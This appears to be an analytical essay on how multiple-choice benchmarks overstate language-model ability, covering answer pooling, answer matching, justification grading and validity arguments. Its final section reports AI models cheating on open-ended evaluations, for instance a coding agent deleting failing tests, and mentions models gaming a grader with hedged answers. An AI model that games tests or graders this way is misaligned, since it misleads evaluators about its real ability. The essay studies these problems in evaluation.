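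Another rule, *answer until correct*, usually produced the ranking closest to users' preferences on LLM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. The model tries again after each wrong answer and earns fewer points with each attempt. This doesn't discourage elimination, since every failed attempt removes one option for the model. It also uses far more tokens. On SuperGPQA, the median model read about 45,700 tokens per question under this rule, compared with 1,600 under ordinary scoring. The two elimination rules and negative marking used only slightly more tokens than ordinary scoring.

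### Requiring a justification

A model that picks the "messiest" number may answer correctly, but it will struggle to explain why that number is correct. Zhang and Nguyen, in *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, therefore propose giving a model credit only if it chooses the right option, justifies the choice and explains why the other options are wrong. This also denies credit for lucky guesses and for wrong calculations that happen to come close to the correct answer.

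One study tested 21 models on 448 questions from GPQA and 500 questions about Amazon's cloud services. Claude models compared each explanation with a reference explanation three times and took the majority verdict. Under this grading, scores fell by 10 to 26 points on GPQA and by 9 to 45 points on the cloud questions. One chemistry question asked for the number of oxygen atoms in the product of a reaction. A model derived the wrong product, but it happened to contain the right number of oxygen atoms.

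The proposal doesn't depend on whether traces are faithful. A model that chose an option because of a shallow cue, then wrote a sound explanation, would still have shown that it understood the subject. Working backwards would probably succeed too, since a model that had tried all four options on the wallet maker's question could correctly explain why three of them are worse.

Some of the drop may not come from guessing, because the judges required a full explanation of every rejected option, and a model could reason correctly but fail for being brief. The four models whose scores fell least on GPQA were all Claude Sonnet models, and the judge on that test was Claude Sonnet 4. They were also among the strongest models tested, so this isn't clear evidence of bias, but a judge from another developer would have been a useful check. The method also needs a reference explanation for every item,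 which many benchmarks lack.

### Pooling the answers to several questions

Eltahir and colleagues propose answer pooling, which combines the options from several questions about the same passage, picture or topic into one list. The model has to match each question with an answer, using each option at most once. This makes elimination harder without anyone having to write new distractors.

Suppose the train question shares a pool of options with four other questions about train speeds. A model can still reject 6, 375 and 600 km/h as absurd, but it may now have to choose between 60 and other questions' answers of 50, 65 and 75. It has to divide 150 by 2.5 to be sure. If the other questions asked about weights and ticket prices instead, the model could tell from the units which four options belonged to the train question, and elimination would work as before.

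Pooling also makes it much harder to guess a whole group correctly. With five separate four-option questions, the chance is

> (1/4)<sup>5</sup> = 1/1,024 ≈ 10<sup>−3</sup>.

In a pool of 20 options, a guesser has 20 choices for the first question, 19 for the next, and so on. The chance of getting all five right is

> 1/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) = 1/1,860,480 ≈ 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>.

Eltahir and colleagues tested 18 models on eight benchmarks of text, images and video, though not every model took every benchmark. Pooling lowered every model's accuracy on every benchmark it took. The researchers call this loss the *elimination credit*, because a model that recognises the right answer should find it in either list. The table gives results for QuALITY, where each group had five questions about one long passage. The last column shows results after the researchers removed two of the five correct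 answers from the pool and told the models that they could answer "none".

| Model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Pooled accuracy (%) | Elimination credit (points) | Unanswerable questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5 | 92.3 | 3.2 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.6 | 87.3 | 4.3 | 27.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3 | 74.6 | 11.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7 | 69.0 | 13.7 | 99.3 |
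| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6 | 56.2 | 20.4 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 | 46.7 | 23.7 | 94.5 |

Weaker models generally lost more, which can change rankings. On QuALITY, gpt-oss-120b led Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points in the ordinary format and trailed it by about 2 points after pooling.

The name "elimination credit" is slightly inaccurate, because a blind guess is also less likely to be correct in a larger pool. If Qwen2.5-7B knew some answers and guessed blindly on the rest, its ordinary score of 70.4 percent would imply that it knew 60.5 percent of the answers. With 20 options, its score would then fall to 62.5 percent, a loss of 7.9 points without any elimination. Blind guessing could therefore account for up to a third of the model's loss.

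Another possible cause is having to read a longer list and answer five questions at once. To test this, the researchers replaced every distractor with a correct answer from an unrelated group. Every text model did at least as well on these pools as in the ordinary format, which suggests that the length of the list was not the problem. But this control also made the task much easier by removing each question's own plausible distractors.

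There is some evidence that pooling confused the weakest models. At least 82 percent of each model's choices came from the question's own four options. Qwen2.5-7B was right only 46.7 percent of the time, so it chose one of the question's own distractors at least 35 percent of the time, compared with 29.6 percent in the ordinary format. The extra options can't directly explain that increase. The 82 percent figure also shows that models could usually tell which options belonged to which question, so they could still have used elimination within each set of four.

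The unanswerable questions test whether a model notices that elimination has left it with no good option. Seven of the eight open-weight models answered between 87 and 100 percent of them. In the test described earlier, which used separate questions and included "none of these" among the options, the same seven models answered only 38 to 56 percent. Many models evidently need to see "none of these" on the list before they will decline.

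All these models ran with little or no reasoning. With more reasoning, they might check each candidate answer against the passage and see their scores drop less, or notice more often when the correct answer is missing.

Pooling needs no new items and no human or model grader, but it only works for benchmarks with several related questions. A larger pool also makes it more likely that a question has two correct answers. A check by three models flagged 7.5 percent of the QuALITY questions for this problem.

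### Answer matching

Removing the options is the surest way to stop a model from using them. Letting the model reason before it sees the options helps, but it still picks from a list at the end. In *answer matching*, the model answers each question in free text, and another language model decides whether the answer means the same as the reference answer, which is usually the correct option from the original test. A program that compares text exactly would reject "16.7 metres per second" for the train question, but a competent matcher should recognise it as 60 km/h.

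Removing the answer options stops a model from eliminating options, using shallow cues in them, working backwards from them or picking the nearest one. A model can still guess a formula or a small whole number, as models did on Ren and colleagues' short-answer problems.

Chandak and colleagues first tested matching on hard problems from MATH, where a rule-based program can reliably grade free-text answers. They collected answers from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared the grades from several methods with the program's grades. They used Scott's π to measure agreement, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

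| Method | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 compares the answer with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B compares the answer with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| The model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| The model answers the ordinary multiple-choice question | 0.26 |
| Researchers take the option the model finds most probable | 0.07 |

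A very small model that compared answers with a reference answer did much better than a large model without one, because comparing two answers is easier than solving the problem. Judging each option separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50 percent, close to the correct figure of 52, but often gave credit for the wrong questions. This matters for the none-of-the-above substitution, which Chandak and colleagues regard as essentially the same kind of test.

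The figure for ordinary multiple choice is low because the model often chose the right option for problems it couldn't solve without seeing the options, not because the answer sheet was wrong. This counts as an error only if the test is meant to measure the ability to produce answers.

Questions with answers in words needed human graders, so two of the researchers independently graded about 800 responses each on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 especially reliable GPQA questions. They kept the questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had only one correct answer. The larger matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even small Qwen3 models came close.

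Without the options, accuracy on these GPQA-Diamond questions fell by more than 20 points, and the best model scored 60 percent. Lucky guesses add 10 points at that level, so they could account for up to half of such a drop. The models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher.

Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice across 17 models. Models wrote longer responses when they had options, often solving the problem first and starting again if their answer wasn't listed. Their shorter responses without options saved roughly enough to cover the cost of the matcher.

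The larger drawback is the loss of questions that depend on their options or have several correct answers. A first filter cut MMLU-Pro from about 12,000 questions to 5,500, and the researchers kept 493 of the 800 they then sampled. If the sample is typical, only about 28 percent of the benchmark is suitable for matching. The remaining questions also lean more towards science and engineering, so a lower score may partly reflect the change in subjects.

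Some multiple-choice questions could still be used if they were rewritten as open-ended ones. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) sorts questions by the type of answer they need, then rewrites and checks each type differently. Models scored up to 20 points higher on the multiple-choice versions than on the open-ended ones. The supplement to the paper's later version (2026) puts the grading error rate at about 2 percent. Most of these errors occur because the same answer, such as a numerical range, can be written in different ways.

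### Errors that a model grader introduces

A matcher can reject a correct answer, such as "water" in the earlier question about plants, because it compares answers with the reference and doesn't check facts. Chandak and colleagues avoided this by removing questions with more than one correct answer, so their agreement figures don't cover such questions. A benchmark could instead list every acceptable answer, but someone would have to find them all. If the reference is wrong, even perfect matching gives the wrong mark.

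The matcher can also accept an answer that it should reject. A model might write that the train's speed is "60 or perhaps 375 km/h" to exploit a matcher that checks only the first figure. Chandak and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts like this. The danger is greater when the judge has no reference answer. In that setting, more than 80 percent of strong judges' errors were wrong answers accepted as correct.

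Even a small error rate can distort comparisons if it differs between models. Suppose two models each answer 60 percent of questions correctly and the matcher never rejects a correct answer. If it accepts 2 percent of one model's wrong answers and 15 percent of the other's, which are vaguer, their scores will be 60.8 and 66 percent. The matcher's overall agreement with human graders could still look excellent if most answers were clear.

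Rankings barely changed when the researchers used three different matchers, and they saw no sign that matchers favoured their own answers. These results are reassuring for ordinary use, but a developer who trains a model against a particular matcher may find weaknesses that these tests missed. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside matched ones for now, since a model that does well only with the matcher would be suspect.

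## What a benchmark score says about capability

Developers can't repair or replace every test, so people who want to know what a model can do often have only an ordinary multiple-choice score. According to *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, three of the four datasets in OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, were multiple-choice, as were 66 percent of the tasks in Meta's announcement of Llama 3.1. The argument that such scores mislead has two premises and a conclusion:

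1. Part of a multiple-choice score comes from strategies that need the options.
2. The situations people want to draw conclusions about rarely supply a list of options that contains the right answer.
3. The score therefore overstates what the model can do in those situations.

### Validity as a series of inferences

Validity belongs to claims about a score, so this argument may defeat one claim without defeating another. *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) proposed a method for testing such claims. The first step is to write out the *interpretive argument*, the inferences and assumptions that lead from the score to a conclusion or decision. The second is to build a *validity argument*, which weighs the evidence for each of them. The professional standards of the time advised test developers to collect several kinds of evidence but gave little help in choosing among them,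 and Kane feared that developers would collect whatever was easiest. His method directs them to the most doubtful assumptions instead.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies a later version of Kane's account to machine learning. The table adapts four of the paper's inferences to a multiple-choice benchmark.

| Inference | Claim about a model that scores 85 percent | Do test-taking strategies threaten it? |
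|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It would score about 85 percent on new questions of the same kind | Hardly, because the strategies should work on those too |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other tests of the ability | Yes, if those tests have no options |
| Conceptualisation | It has the ability itself, such as scientific reasoning, to that degree | Yes, if choosing from a list leaves out part of the ability |
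| Decision | Someone should use it for a certain purpose | Yes, if the purpose requires it to produce answers |

The first row explains why a bigger test doesn't help: it would only estimate a model's multiple-choice accuracy more precisely.

Many developers give no evidence for the later inferences. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4 percent of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what its developers intended. Multiple-choice questions appeared in 40.0 percent of the benchmarks and were the only format in 18.5 percent, while fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. These figures are approximate because reviewers of the same papers agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale that corrects for chance). Bean and colleagues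 recommend that developers measure how format affects performance, as the comparisons with free-text versions do.

### Does knowledge make the marks legitimate?

Those comparisons support the first premise for most large models, even after allowing for lucky guesses. The usual objection is that many test-taking strategies use real knowledge. Balepur and colleagues found these strategies more often than shallow cues in the traces they coded, so at least part of the models' scores seems to reflect real knowledge.

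The objection is right about the knowledge, but it doesn't contradict the premise, which is only that the marks depend on the options. Without the list of speeds in the train question, a model that knew roughly how fast freight trains go could conclude only that the answer is probably between 30 and 120 km/h, which is little use to a dispatcher who needs an arrival time.

People also eliminate possibilities at work. A doctor rules out the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms one by one, but has to come up with the list first. Suppose a model picks the right diagnosis 90 percent of the time when the list contains it, and the lists it writes itself contain the right diagnosis 70 percent of the time. If the two rates are independent, the model will be right in 0.70 × 0.90 = 63 percent of cases. It would score 90 percent on an exam that supplies the list.

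### Do real uses supply a list?

There is some direct evidence for the second premise. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* cites Ouyang and colleagues (2023), who studied ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Only 7.2 percent of the tasks resembled multiple-choice questions. The sample is old and may not be typical. We can also learn little from it about companies that use models to sort documents or route customers' messages to departments, where the software does supply a list of options.

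Even sorting customer messages by department differs from an exam, because a message may belong to two departments or to none, while an exam question is meant to have exactly one correct option. When Eltahir and colleagues removed the correct answers from their pooled lists, most of the open-weight models almost always chose one of the remaining options, although the instructions allowed them to answer "none". A high exam score is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice when no department fits. The argument applies to most uses, but not to tasks that do resemble a multiple-choice exam.

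### Does the conclusion follow?

The evidence indicates that, for most strong models, a multiple-choice score overstates how often they would answer the same questions correctly without options. Distractors mislead some small models, so their scores can understate what they know. Work differs from an exam in many other ways, so a model might do better or worse at work than on the same questions without options. Some of the differences help the model. For example, it may be able to search for information, run a calculation or ask what the user meant.

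The evidence also comes from studies that were not designed to fit together, a problem that *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) discusses for AI evaluation in general. Kane later wrote that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, but this assumes that the links connect. In AI, different groups usually produce the evidence separately, and someone combines it afterwards.

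The argument against multiple-choice scores has the same weakness. None of the studies behind it tested the same models on a multiple-choice exam, then on a free-text version of that exam, and then in a job.

### Ranking models

How much the bias matters depends on what the score is used for. Consider two hypothetical models that take an exam of 100 questions with four options each. Model A can solve 80 questions without seeing the options and guesses at random on the rest. Model B can solve only 60 that way. On another 30, it rules out two wrong options and guesses between the other two, and on the last 10 it rules out all three wrong options.

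| Source of marks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can solve without options | 80 | 60 |
| Blind guessing (average) | 5 | 0 |
| Elimination (average) | 0 | 25 |
| Score with options | 85 | 85 |

The models tie on the exam, but they would be 20 points apart in free text.

A biased score can still rank models correctly if the bias is similar for all of them. The exploitation score *E*, which is the gain from options beyond random guessing, shows how similar it has to be. For two models and *k* options,

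> difference with options = (*k* − 1)/*k* × difference in free text + difference in *E*.

Model A has an *E* of 0 and Model B 15, so the difference between their exam scores is 0.75 × 20 − 15 = 0. With four options, the exam ranks two models in the wrong order when the weaker one's *E* is higher than the stronger one's by more than three quarters of the free-text gap. If every model had the same *E*, the order would be correct however large *E* was.

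The best-known evidence that model rankings can hold when scores fall comes from ImageNet, a benchmark in which models classify photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers built a new test set by the original method, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on it, but their order stayed the same. They conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which model is better much more strongly than claims about error rates. But the new test set kept the same format, so the result shows only that the ranking holds for new photographs, which is a less demanding test than removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions.

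Pooling the options of several questions changes the format but keeps the answer on the list. Eltahir and colleagues report rank correlations between ordinary and pooled scores of 0.87 to 0.97 on text benchmarks, and 0.65 to 0.82 on those with images or video. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, pooling moved InternVL3-8B from fourth of nine models to last. High correlations are also easier to get when the models range from very weak to very strong, as the text models did. A buyer usually has to choose among a few close competitors, and a small difference in *E* can reverse their order. A multiple-choice ranking is therefore fairly trustworthy when the gaps between models are large, but much less so when they are small.

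### Tracking progress

People measure progress by comparing older models with newer ones, but *E* may have changed in between. Suppose last year's model has a free-text accuracy of 50 percent and an *E* of 5 points, and this year's has 60 percent and 15 points. With four options, they score 67.5 and 85 percent. Their benchmark scores differ by 17.5 points, although their free-text accuracies differ by only 10. This is most likely when a developer replaces an ordinary model with a reasoning model, since reasoning models generally had a larger *E*.

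Near the top of the scale, multiple-choice scores understate improvement instead. If free-text accuracy rises from 80 to 90 percent while the score with options rises from 97 to 99, the benchmark makes a large improvement look negligible. A series of multiple-choice scores may therefore exaggerate progress in one period and understate it in the next.

### Comparing models with people

When a model does well on a medical exam, people often compare its mark with the pass mark for doctors. Human candidates also raise their marks by eliminating options and guessing what the examiner wanted. This is a good reply to the charge that the model cheated, and it makes the comparison reasonable as long as the claim is only about exam marks.

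The claim that the model is as competent as a doctor needs much more evidence than an exam score. According to *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, the most important inferences are about what a score implies and what decisions follow from it, and the evidence they need depends on how the score is used. A pass mark is used to make decisions about people who have also treated patients under supervision, which a model with the same mark has not done. There is also no reason to assume that models and people gain equally from seeing the answer options. To find out, researchers would have to give both groups the exam with and without the options.

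Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared physicians and language models on a multiple-choice exam. Six leading models from late 2025 wrote difficult medical questions with five options, judged which were valid, and then took the resulting 300-question exam. Five physicians answered 90 of the questions and scored 85.6 percent, while the models together scored 94.4 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 14 or 15 points.

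The design may also have favoured the models, because they had written and approved the questions and their joint score counted a question as correct if any three of the six got it right. Since both groups saw the answer options, the result can't show which would do better at diagnosing a patient without them.

### Predicting performance at work

Test-taking strategies undermine this use most, because it relies on every inference in the table. If an employer's questions were like those on the invented exam, Model A would answer 80 percent of them correctly and Model B 60 percent. The employer could not see this difference in the models' exam scores, which are tied.

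A benchmark score can still mislead when the answer options are removed. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. An employer would learn more by testing both models on a sample of the actual work, graded by someone who knows the work.

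### Which models gain most from the options

Evaluators could at least correct for test-taking strategies if they knew which models gain most from them, but two of the main studies seem to disagree on this. In *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, reasoning models generally had the highest *E*. In Eltahir and colleagues' QuALITY results, the weakest models had the largest elimination credit, which is the accuracy a model loses when its options are pooled.

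*E* compares choosing an answer with producing one, while the elimination credit compares choosing from a short list with choosing from a long one. Two more invented models show how much the two measures can differ.

| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text accuracy (%) | 60 | 40 |
| Accuracy with four options (%) | 95 | 70 |
| Accuracy with pooled options (%) | 94 | 48 |
| *E* (points) | 25 | 15 |
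| Elimination credit (points) | 1 | 22 |

Model C can't always produce the answer itself, but it can pick it out of almost any list of options. Model D gets many of its marks by ruling out the weak options on a short list. Which model gains more depends on which of the two measures is used, and both results are correct.

The studies also ran their models differently. Both tested Qwen3-32B, which the first study counted as a reasoning model, but Eltahir and colleagues switched its reasoning off. Their strongest models were Gemini versions from 2026, also run with little or no reasoning, whereas the first study's closed reasoning model was OpenAI's o3 from 2025. Neither study shows how much answer options raise the score of a leading 2026 model when it reasons at length.

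The maximum possible score further distorts the comparison. Nearly all the reasoning models in the first study scored above 90 percent when given answer options. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3 percent without them, so it could not have gained more than 22.7 points. Less capable models had more room to gain, and the three reasoning models with the highest *E* had fewer than 14 billion parameters. Among reasoning models, size and *E* were unrelated. The study therefore supports a difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones, but not the claim that stronger models gain more.

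The pooling results don't show that weaker models always gain more, either. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, Gemma 3 12B had the lowest ordinary score, 31.1 percent, and lost the least from pooling, 1.2 points. A model that scores close to chance has little elimination credit to lose, provided it can still identify which four options belong to each question. The two gpt-oss models lost the most on GPQA, about 15 points each, and had ordinary scores of 55.7 and 65.5 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88.7 percent and lost 7.5 points. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 26B lost the most and had the fourth-best ordinary score of the 11 models.

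Elimination credit seems to be largest when a test is neither very easy nor nearly impossible for a model. On QuALITY, even the weakest model scored 70 percent in the ordinary format, so scores ranged from middling to high, and the weakest model's score fell the most. Differences in the measure, the reasoning setting and the difficulty of the test explain most of the apparent conflict. To settle the rest, researchers could test the same models on the same questions in free-text, four-option and pooled form, with reasoning on and off.

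### Tests near their ceiling

Many multiple-choice tests are now so easy that they can't distinguish between the best models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, scored 96 percent on GPQA Diamond. The test has 198 questions, so Astra got about eight wrong, and each question is worth about half a percentage point. The standard error of this score is about 1.4 points, so a rival's lead of one or two points is hard to distinguish from luck.

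A score this high also says surprisingly little about how the model would do without options. Suppose it picks the right option on a share *g* of the questions that it can't solve in free text. Its free-text accuracy *x* then satisfies

> *x* + (1 − *x*)*g* = 0.96.

If the model guesses blindly, *g* is 0.25 and *x* is 94.7 percent. If it can always discard two distractors, *g* is 0.5 and *x* is 92 percent. If it finds the right option on four out of five of the questions it can't solve, *g* is 0.8 and *x* is only 80 percent. The score is the same in all three cases, but the differences in *x* would matter a great deal to a laboratory that wanted to use the model.

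The last few points of a score may also depend more on faults in the test than on the models. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, traced the MedQA questions that OpenAI's o1 got wrong to the websites they came from. The model missed 63 of 1,273 questions, for an accuracy of 95 percent. Of those 63 questions, 26 (41 percent) were faulty. The benchmark had left out a picture needed to answer 14 of them, and the other 12 were ambiguous and had since been corrected on the original websites.

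A model that missed only these 26 questions would score 98 percent. To score higher, it would have to guess what a missing picture showed or match a doubtful answer key. There may be more such questions, because Liu and colleagues checked only the ones that o1 got wrong.

New questions don't necessarily restore the differences between models. The six models scored between 85.7 and 91.7 percent on the exam that Prem and colleagues had models write. The differences were not significant, although the study could easily have missed gaps smaller than about 9 points. The models differed much more in their ability to write valid questions. The panel of models accepted 94.8 percent of the questions from OpenAI's model and 46.0 percent of those from DeepSeek's. Writing a good question is closer to open-ended work than choosing an option is, but the models on the panel may share misconceptions.

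### Cheating on open-ended tasks

Evaluators can avoid both multiple-choice options and score ceilings by giving models long practical tasks, such as writing software, but the results can depend on how they score cheating. METR, an evaluation organisation, summarises performance on such tasks as a *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR did not consider the estimates robust.

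A model's score can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose that in ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds without cheating four times, cheats three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if the evaluator excludes the attempts that involved cheating, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success.

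Such differences can change a time horizon greatly. If the success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the tasks double in length, raising it by 20 points at every length makes the horizon four times as long. METR's highest figure is at least 24 times its lowest.

Every way of scoring attempts in which a model cheated can mislead. Counting them as failures understates the model's ability if it could have done the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out overstates the ability of a model that cheats mainly on tasks it can't do.

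Cheating of this kind differs from using the format of an exam. *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark for detecting it, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes the tests its program fails instead of fixing the bug. The agent breaks the rules, and the program still doesn't work. A model that rejects three absurd speeds and chooses 60 km/h has followed the instruction to choose an option, and its answer is correct. But the boundary depends on the instructions. If models were required to solve each problem before considering the options, working backwards from the options would break the rules.

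Eliminating answer choices and cheating can both make a score overstate ability, but cheating is also evidence about how the model behaves. A company has good reason not to give its code to an agent that deletes tests, however capable it is, whereas elimination on an exam gives no such reason for distrust.

The remedies also differ. If the record of an attempt shows that the model deleted a test, the evaluator can rescore the attempt. The letter a model picks on a multiple-choice question doesn't show how the model chose it, so the evaluator has to change the question instead.
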